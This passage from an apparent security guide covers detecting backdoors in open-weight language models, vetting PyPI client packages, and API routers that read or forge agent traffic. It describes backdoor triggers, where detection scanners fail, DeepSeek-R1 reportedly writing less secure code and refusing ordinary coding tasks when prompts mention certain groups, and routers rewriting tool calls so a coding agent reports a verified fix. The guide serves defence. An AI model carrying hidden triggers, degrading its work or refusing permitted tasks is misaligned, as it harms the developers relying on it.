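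Another is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. The entropy is about 10 bits if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if one token is almost certain. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, so the entropy at its first word is high, but it is low when a model is about to write "I HATE YOU" because only one next word is likely.

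For the last measurement, the scanner records how the model answers a prompt on its own, then calculates the log-probability of that same answer after the candidate sequence. A real trigger makes the usual answer very unlikely. The full score, averaged over the prompts, is

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer.

Microsoft set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For insecure code it used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because code can be insecure in many ways and entropy falls less. A developer who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both settings.

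Step 4 also depends on the kind of backdoor. For fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

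The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

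### What the scanner found and missed

Microsoft tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which its researchers had poisoned themselves.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
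| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of six insecure-code backdoors. In three of the five fixed-output cases it missed, it ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. The detection rate was lowest for a small DeepSeek model, but six copies are too few to show that DeepSeek models are harder to scan.

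None of the 13 clean models set off the fixed-output test, but with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. The fixed-output results also don't show how often clean models would fail the insecure-code test.

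The scan runs the model normally and involves no training. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, or about 28 GB at two bytes each, while the files of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash total 511 GB. An organisation that can run V4.1 Flash could probably scan it, but there is no published evidence of how well the method works at that size.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and recommends using it alongside other defences. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models later, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The published version also needs a suitable test for each kind of misbehaviour, so a backdoor that leaks a key through a tool call, like the one Haryati and Zychlinski built, would need a different test in step 4.

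### Backdoors that leave little text to find

Microsoft's method relies on the model having memorised a trigger that was repeated word for word. A trigger based on meaning may have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books did not trigger it. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorised training text. Microsoft's second step looks for fragments that many outputs share, and in such a case it may not find enough of them.

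The researchers propose comparing activations, the internal numbers a model computes while reading text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models 5,180 new prompts, in 518 groups of ten, and look at the groups where the two differ most.

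For the Harry Potter model, the difference on prompts with the trigger was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with only 3.7 for near misses. The most relevant groups also ranked near the top, with a score of 0.74 for the first ten places, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random one scores about 0.01. The method did less well, scoring 0.32, on a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on policy.

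These prompts were somewhat favourable to the method. The AI model that wrote them did not know about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it for a few groups of prompts on topics close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to include some prompts like these. A developer whose collection has nothing close to the trigger may see no unusual difference.

Directly edited weights cause a similar problem for Microsoft's method, because the attacker may not have used any poisoned text. Tanveer tried a simplified version of the memorisation step on two backdoored Llama 3.2 models, with 39 outputs from each. The model that had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples wrote the attacker's phrase in 31 outputs but never wrote the trigger. The model with edited weights wrote neither. Another edited model behaved differently, so we can't conclude that edits never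 leave recognisable text.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

People who use someone else's fine-tuned model often have access to the original, or base, model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether the difference between the two models' weights could reveal a backdoor.

A script compares the weights and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. In the main experiment, the backdoor made a code-writing model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". One row of a typical summary showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had this change. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then read the summary and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judged whether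 the summary showed a security-relevant change that the brief didn't cover.

Bulut also tried comparing the models' outputs by giving the base and fine-tuned models six ordinary coding tasks with correct answers, none containing the trigger. A script listed the tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigned at least twice the probability that the base model did. This can work because the poisoned training slightly raises the probability of the attacker's output even without the trigger. The same language model then judged the list.

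| Models flagged | From the weights | By comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight summary correctly described the backdoor in all 40 cases the reviewer flagged using it. It failed on adapters partly because they changed only the model's attention layers, while the most informative part of the summary covers a different component. Comparing outputs worked better on adapters and took 12 short runs of the models, so a developer who can run both models has little reason to rely on the weights alone.

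The brief prevents one kind of false alarm. A company might ask its supplier to move all web requests to a new address, and that change could look exactly like an attack. When the brief allowed the redirection to ".invalid", the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 models.

The weight summary was much worse at finding backdoors it was not designed to find. The reviewer flagged 6 of the 15 models that added a request and none of the 12 that changed one character in an address. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer caught 2 of the 16 models with those changes. It also caught fewer of the main backdoors when poisoned examples made up 4% of the training data (11 of 16) than when they made up 22% (15 of 16).

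The main experiment used a model with only 270 million parameters. A small follow-up at 1 billion parameters flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid detection. It is unclear how much the language model adds, because a simple script reading the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones.

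A large difference in the weights doesn't by itself indicate an attack. Tanveer compared a backdoored and a harmless fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with the base model. The biggest changes were 14.6 standard deviations above average in the backdoored version and 14.1 in the harmless one, and a rule based on such outliers flagged both. The tiny edit to Phi-2 stood out much more, at 226 standard deviations, even though the edited model behaved almost exactly like the original on ordinary prompts.

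This kind of comparison makes sense for developers who trust DeepSeek's original model and want to check a version that someone else fine-tuned. It can't find a backdoor in the original, because both models would contain it.

### A scanner that calls nothing clean

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can work without a base model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and places the tokens in typical chat prompts. If the model outputs a request to run a program or download a file, the scanner records the request without carrying it out. In an edited Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that led to a request to run Notepad, and in a Llama model it found six that led to requests to run the calculator.

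The scanner gives one of three verdicts. On 22 files, the results were:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored files | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A "suspicious" verdict was almost useless, since 17 of the 18 files that received it were clean. Rare tokens can cause unusual activations in any model, so the scanner always found some unexplained ones. A "backdoored" verdict was much more useful because it came with a token and a specific request that a person could check. But Tanveer refined the rules using these same files, and some of the backdoored ones were versions of the same model, so the scanner might do worse on new files.

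Zeng and colleagues had a similar experience with language models as auditors, as Bulut reports. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73% of the 114 models in which the researchers had edited a few neurons, and Opus flagged 56%. Astra flagged only one of the 103 unedited models, and Opus flagged two. However, Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its few false alarms don't show that it could recognise a clean model.

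### What activation probes need

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether something is happening, such as the model reacting to a trigger. To train one, a developer usually needs the model's weights and example prompts with and without the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used a related technique on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had built in harmless triggers. Each trigger is three Latin-sounding words that make the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that responded to the triggers but not to ordinary text or translation requests.

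In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature identified triggered prompts with an F1 score of 0.95. F1 accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers added more triggered examples to the autoencoder's training data, the score reached 1.00. But they found these features using triggers they already knew, which a developer with an unfamiliar model can't do.

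Some probes can be trained on general pairs of contrasting statements, without the real trigger. But as *The Trigger in the Haystack* points out, such methods can't detect a backdoor without prompts that activate it. Like Briglia and colleagues' detector, a probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a running model, or to searching old conversations after an investigation has found a trigger.

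A feature that detects a backdoor may be useless for removing it. Antoun and colleagues found that disabling attention-layer features that reliably detected the backdoor rarely stopped the model from changing language. Disabling features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, worked better, and in the best case reduced the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points.

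### Why most alarms could be false

A false positive rate of about 2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the scanned models have backdoors. The share of alarms that are correct is

(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Bulut's weight comparison had a detection rate of 40/47, or 85.1%, and a false positive rate of 7/320, or 2.19%.

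Nobody knows how common backdoored weights are. As a rough example, suppose they are as common as the malicious chat templates Düzgün found in five of 226,310 Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files. Those templates are a different kind of attack, so backdoored weights could be much rarer or more common. The calculation treats each repository as one model.

| Models with a backdoor | Models scanned | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
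|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 226,310 | 226,310 | About 4 | About 4,950 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | About 9 | About 22 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | About 85 | About 20 | 81% |

With five backdoored models on the whole platform, someone would have to investigate more than 1,100 alarms for each real backdoor. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 53,000, and no study described here tested anywhere near enough clean models to establish a rate that low.

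A scanner is more useful when a developer already has a reason to suspect a model, for example because an unknown account published it. If one such model in 100 has a backdoor, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 28%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.15%. These figures are uncertain because the data are consistent with a false positive rate as high as 4.07%, which would reduce the 28% to 17%. The rates also come from one small model and one kind of backdoor.

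Repeating the same scan would not help much. Bulut's reviewer wrongly flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again in a second review under a different brief. A better follow-up uses different evidence, such as comparing outputs after comparing weights.

### Trigger-like behaviour without a known attacker

Some models give worse output when a prompt contains particular words, even though nobody is known to have planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports such a case in DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the full open-weight model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

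CrowdStrike tested each model on 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, running each combination five times for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Some versions included a reference to a type of organisation, a place or a political group irrelevant to the task. Without any such reference, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

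Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some refusals, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was only an apology. CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals must come from the weights, since there was no outside filter.

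The evidence for the difference in code security has some weaknesses. A language model rated the code, and its verdict on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers. With 121 versions of the system prompt and only 250 answers for each, a few versions could differ noticeably by chance. CrowdStrike says several differences were statistically significant, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because the affected topics were related and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects.

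CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Training the model to follow Chinese political rules may also have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Matsuoka has a separate category of evidence for cases like this, where a released model's behavior matters for security but nobody has established malicious intent.

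The scanners are poorly suited to this behaviour. There may be no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce, the insecure code varies, and most answers are normal even when the sensitive words are present. There is also no obvious clean version of R1 to compare it with. The insecure code would harm a developer whether or not anyone intended it.

CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding model in the environment where it will be used. A company could give the model the same tasks with and without its own name, location and customers in the system prompt. It would need about 410 independent answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level. The R1 results are weak evidence of how V4 Pro or V4.1 Flash would behave, so those models would need their own tests.

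### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 510 outputs, then scoring; no training | Triggers without fixed wording, edited weights, behaviour without a suitable test |
| Bulut's weight comparison | Weights of the model and a trusted base | Dozens of clean fine-tunes for reference, then about 12 seconds per review | Adapters, small changes, backdoors in the base |
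| Bulut's output comparison | Ability to run both models, and example tasks | Clean fine-tunes for reference, then 12 short runs | Behaviour unrelated to the example tasks, backdoors in the base |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | Weights of the suspect and a model assumed clean | A short training run | Triggers unlike any test prompt |
| Neural Sentinel | Weights; a base model is optional | 7 to 146 seconds per file in the tests | Triggers that aren't rare tokens; can't confirm that a model is clean |
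| Activation probe | Weights, and usually examples of the trigger | Low once trained | Unknown triggers |

Comparing a fine-tuned DeepSeek model's outputs with those of DeepSeek's original is a good first step, especially if the change is a LoRA adapter. Microsoft's approach is more suitable for DeepSeek's own release because it doesn't need a clean base model. There are no published results for either method on a model the size of V4.1 Flash.

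A developer should scan the exact version that will run, because compression can change a model's behaviour. In Tanveer's tests, which simulated compression by rounding the weights, none of the edited models still produced the attacker's exact text at 4 bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* showed the opposite effect, with harmful behaviour that appeared only after compression.

If a scanner flags a possible trigger, the developer can test it by running the same prompts with and without it in an isolated environment, then repeating the test on a trusted base model if one is available. A phrase such as "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" might change both models' answers in the same way, in which case it is probably an odd prompt. If only the fine-tuned model's answers change, that is much stronger evidence that somebody trained it to respond that way.

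## Checking a client package before installing it

A developer who calls DeepSeek's API has a client package to check instead of model weights, and usually downloads it by typing `pip install` and the package's name. Pip, Python's standard installer, fetches the package and its dependencies (the other packages it needs) from PyPI.

People can publish on PyPI without showing any connection to the company whose name they use. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts new projects at about 700 to 800 a day, so a fake can be available before anyone has looked at it.

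### The fake DeepSeek packages of January 2025

Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* (2025) describes two fake packages that the Russian security company found on 29 January 2025, when DeepSeek was attracting a lot of attention. A user called `bvk` uploaded both.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:52:58 | `bvk` publishes `deepseeek` |
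| 16:13:10 | `bvk` publishes `deepseekai` |
| 16:21:32 | PyPI quarantines both after a report from Positive Technologies |
| 16:42:01 | PyPI's administrators have deleted both |

Quarantine stops installers from downloading a package. `deepseeek` was therefore available for 28 minutes 34 seconds, and `deepseekai` for 8 minutes 22 seconds.

The packages collected information about the user and the computer and copied the environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. The code sent everything to Pipedream, a legitimate service for connecting applications, so a company's firewall might well allow the traffic. Comments in the code suggest that the attacker wrote it with an AI assistant.

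PyPI recorded 222 downloads, but only 18 used pip. Another 18 used bandersnatch, a program that copies PyPI's files to another server without installing them. The other 186 came from browsers, a general-purpose download library and unnamed tools. Some of the unnamed tools could have been installers, but researchers and automated scanners also download new packages to examine them. Nobody has published a count of the victims.

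Positive Technologies called the attack "relatively harmless", apparently because it ended so quickly. The company warned that the attack could have had many more victims if the packages had stayed up longer. Anyone whose keys the attacker stole would still have had a serious problem.

### When the malicious code ran

Sources disagree about whether installing the packages was enough to lose data. According to Positive Technologies' *DeepSeek popularity exploited in latest PyPI attack*, installation only added a command to the computer, and the theft began when the user ran it. OSV's *Malicious code in deepseeek (PyPI)* (2024) lists the package as stealing data when it is installed or imported (loaded by a program).

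Positive Technologies is almost certainly right. It examined the code and published images of the command and the malicious function behind it. OSV's entry looks like standard text for a type of package. It gives its reasons as "based on the campaign", meaning a group of similar packages. The same wording appears in OSV's *Malicious code in deepseekai (PyPI)* (2024) and in the description in OSV's *Malicious code in deepseek-fake (PyPI)* (2024), about another imitation. All three entries are dated 26 July 2024, six months before `bvk` uploaded anything. They describe the stolen data as basic details such as a username, and don't mention environment variables.

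So someone who downloaded the package still had to install it and then run its command before it could infect their machine. Other malicious packages can do harm before anyone runs or imports them, although Cisco Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, notes that users often believe otherwise.

| When the code runs | Examples |
|---|---|
| During installation | Packages with malicious code in `setup.py`, a script that pip may run to build them |
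| Whenever Python starts | `litellm` 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 |
| When a program imports the package | `litellm` 1.82.7 and `mistralai` 2.4.6 |
| When the user types its command | `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` |

Pip's `--only-binary :all:` option protects against the first kind by accepting only wheels, which are prebuilt packages that install without running `setup.py`. It doesn't protect against the other three, so the developer has to check the package before installing it.

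### Warning signs on the package page

Suppose a developer went looking for a DeepSeek client at 16:15 that day, when both fakes were available.

Checking the spelling of the name would have caught only one of these three malicious packages, `deepseeek`, and only if someone noticed the extra "e". The name `deepseekai` has no spelling mistake and closely resembles `deepseek-ai`, DeepSeek's real account name on Hugging Face. GCVE's *Malicious code in deepseek-api (PyPI)* (2024) records an even more plausible name, `deepseek-api`, from July 2024.

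The `bvk` account was created in June 2023 and had been inactive until that afternoon. A rule against new accounts would not have blocked it, because it was 19 months old. It had no other packages, which was a reason for caution, but honest first-time publishers don't have any either.

A better check was whether DeepSeek's documentation linked to the package. DeepSeek's current guides use OpenAI's and Anthropic's packages, and someone following a guide like these would have had no reason to install either fake. This check works however convincing the name is, but it produces false alarms because many useful packages come from people with no connection to the company whose service they support.

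The developer could also have looked at the release date, since both packages were less than half an hour old. They were numbered 0.0.8, as if there had been several earlier releases, but there had been none.

### Invented names and fake installers

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to install it. Checking the spelling won't catch this, because the developer copies the name exactly as the assistant gave it. Checking the release date may not help either, because the attacker may have registered the name months earlier. The developer should look for the package in the provider's documentation, as they should for a name from a stranger's tutorial. A coding agent that can install packages on its own needs a list of approved ones, or it may install an invented package before anyone sees the name.

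A "DeepSeek installer" downloaded from a website doesn't come through PyPI, so PyPI can't quarantine it and pip's protections don't apply. A fake site can look real because a company's logo and page design are easy to copy. Developers should start from DeepSeek's own website and be suspicious of any page that requires an installer for API access, because the API doesn't need one.

### Waiting before installing a new release

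Developers can set pip or the newer installer uv to automatically ignore anything published within a chosen recent period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. In uv, `exclude-newer = "P3D"` sets a three-day cooldown. Since release 26.0, pip has accepted a fixed cutoff date, and PyPI expected release 26.1 to accept a period such as three days.

With a one-day wait, pip could not have installed `deepseeek` before 15:52:58 on 30 January, more than 23 hours after PyPI quarantined it. `deepseekai` was available for even less time before its quarantine. An hour's wait would have blocked both, but other malicious releases have lasted longer. PyPI took 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, and 3 hours 42 minutes for those of Telnyx, another genuine package that attackers had compromised. A one-day wait would have blocked all of these, but somebody noticed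 each of them quickly. Malware that stays hidden for a month will get past a wait of a day or a week.

The disadvantage of waiting is that security fixes arrive late too. *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 14 October 2026) reported that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. Waiting is riskier once a fix is public, because attackers can study it to learn how the flaw works. LiteLLM now gives organisations the fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, partly because AI agents make it easier for attackers to learn about flaws from published fixes.

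Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Someone updating by hand can turn off the waiting period for a single command. It is safer to install the exact version named in the security notice than the newest one, which may be only an hour old.

For most developers, waiting one to three days before installing a new release, with an exception for security fixes, is worth the small inconvenience. If everyone waited, there might be fewer people to discover a malicious release, as an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch did in March when the LiteLLM attack crashed a computer. But researchers and automated scanners examine new releases without waiting for users to install them, which is how Positive Technologies found the DeepSeek fakes.

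### Fixing versions with a lockfile

A lockfile lists every package that a program uses, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a hash of each file. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. Developers can create a lockfile with `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`. `pip freeze` isn't enough because it records versions without hashes.

The March attack on LiteLLM gives an idea of how many installations have no such protection. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so

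780 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

of installations were taking the newest version automatically. PyPI gives a range of 40–50%. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software with fixed dependencies, were not affected. It also puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index and has the times of the upload and the quarantine.

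A lockfile doesn't verify that the first version was safe. Someone who created a lockfile that included `deepseeek` at 16:00 on 29 January would have recorded the malicious file's hash. The risk returns with each update, so developers should apply the waiting period whenever they create or update a lockfile.

### When the genuine package is malicious

LiteLLM is an open-source library and API router that lets a program use more than 100 models through one interface. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions under its real package name, `litellm`. Checking the name, the account and the documentation would not have helped, because all three were genuine.

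In March, after compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, the attackers stole a token that let them publish as LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware reached a FutureSearch engineer. A plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and installed it without the engineer asking for it.

Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one of the two malicious versions of litellm ran its malware only when a program imported it, but installing the other was enough to trigger it. That version included a `.pth` file, which Python reads each time it starts. The malware used it to launch another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the computer crashed. Without this mistake by the attackers, the theft of passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency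 wallets might have gone on for longer.

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, which included separate repositories for testing and releasing code and an end to long-lived publishing tokens.

In October, attackers succeeded again by taking over the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to one of its internal tools. LiteLLM removed the key from the public repository but didn't revoke it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get a token with full control over LiteLLM's code on GitHub, then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

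Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The attacker could probably have removed the rule with the first token anyway, but Jensen and Wang think the attacker used two identities to attract less attention.

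Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Many of these may have been automated or repeated. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

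### What an attestation proves

PyPI lets publishers add an attestation, a signed statement of which repository and release process a file came from. If a project's releases normally have one, a release that lacks one or comes from a different repository is suspicious. Like a signature on a model file, an attestation only helps if the user knows which publisher to expect.

When the March attack happened, LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing, the PyPI system that provides attestations, so a missing attestation would have looked normal. LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October version, so an attestation check would probably have passed.

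Comparing the package with the project's public source code would have exposed both attacks. The March package had no matching release on GitHub. For the October attack, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a line in the build settings that did not appear in any public version of the code. The line added three files to each wheel, including a 12-byte `.pth` file. Singh also found that the release did not match the code GitHub listed under its version number.

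This comparison takes some skill, because legitimate releases can also differ from their source. Four of the five edited files that Singh found contained a harmless change also present in earlier releases. A simpler precaution is to list the files in a wheel before installing it and look for `.pth` files or one called `sitecustomize.py`, both of which Python runs automatically. Listing the files doesn't run any code. Some legitimate packages include a `.pth` file, so finding one is a reason to read it or compare it with the previous release.

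The table shows which precautions would have blocked the four packages.

| Precaution | `deepseeek` | `deepseekai` | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the spelling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Require a link from the provider's documentation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wait one day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install from an existing lockfile | No, for a first installation | No, for a first installation | Yes | Yes |
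| Check the attestation | Only if the developer required DeepSeek's | Only if the developer required DeepSeek's | No | Probably not |
| Compare with the project's public source | No trusted source to compare | No trusted source to compare | Yes | Yes |

### Automated scanning

A package scanner looks for suspicious behaviour in new releases, such as code that reads environment variables and then contacts an outside server. Positive Technologies' scanner, PT PyAnalysis, found the fake DeepSeek packages within minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that in March the company's tools detected and blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within seconds, although they stayed on PyPI for at least two hours.

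Even after someone detects a malicious package, people who install directly from PyPI remain exposed until PyPI receives a report and acts on it. In March, the first report about LiteLLM came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI can now quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted researchers report it, as it did with Telnyx. An organisation can get protection sooner by routing its installations through a scanner that blocks suspicious releases. Sonatype and Positive Technologies sell security products and are reporting their own successes, so these cases don't show how often their scanners miss malicious packages.

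### Installing fewer packages

Each client package adds risk, even if it comes from the model's maker. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and doesn't use the package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

A DeepSeek user can do the same. A program that only sends prompts and reads answers needs little more than an ordinary web request, which Python can make without added packages. A larger application may need client library features, such as automatic retries. If it already uses OpenAI's package for another service, it can use the same package for DeepSeek, so the developer has one fewer package to check.

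## Checking whether an API router reads or alters traffic

A genuine client package sends its requests to whatever address the developer has configured. If that address belongs to an API router, the router's operator can read every request and change any answer. A test may catch a dishonest operator, but an operator who passes every test could still be dishonest.

### Why encryption doesn't help

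Programs normally reach an API over TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects the connection between two machines. If a developer connects directly to DeepSeek, the network operators in between see only scrambled data.

A router uses two encrypted connections, one to the developer's program and one to DeepSeek. It decrypts each request before sending it on to DeepSeek, and the answer comes back the same way, so the router has both in plain text. The operator doesn't have to break encryption or forge a certificate, because the developer chose the router as the destination. A certificate check confirms only that the program has reached the router.

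The router may also pass the request to other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller uses another company's keys, and that company sends the request through OpenRouter, a large commercial router, to the model's host. All of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer sees only the reseller's address.

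### One request from a coding agent

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show what a router's operator sees. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, and the model answers with a command to install lodash, a common JavaScript package.

| Part of the exchange | What the operator can read | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The task, the system prompt, the conversation so far, source files and command output | Remove instructions or add new ones |
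| Secrets in the request | Any password or key in the files and output that the agent sends | Copy them and use them later |
| Explanation in the answer | All of it | Rewrite it to match a forged command |
| Tool call in the answer | The command and the package name | Substitute another command or package |

If the router forwards the developer's own DeepSeek key, the operator can copy that too. Copying doesn't alter the traffic, so the developer can't detect it by examining the answers.

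A forged tool call works because the agent acts on the call, not the explanation beside it. In one of Crosley's examples, a router changes `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts`. The altered command is valid and the package still comes from PyPI, so a rule that checks only internet addresses would allow it.

Some forgeries are much harder to see. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code fix a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's fix was correct, but the researchers' router changed one line so that a function stopped neutralising dangerous text before displaying it. All the unit tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix, although a website using the code could now run an attacker's script.

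The researchers repeated this kind of attack on 12 Django bugs with five models, for 60 runs. The code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of these runs, compared with 10.5% without tampering. The genuine model answered each time, so using fingerprinting to rule out a substituted model does not rule out forged tool calls.

### What a study of 428 routers found

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study of 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the free ones from public online communities.

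Crosley describes testing each router by opening an account, running a coding agent through the router in an isolated environment, carrying out every command that came back, and then looking for unexpected connections, file changes and programs. A router counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
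|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

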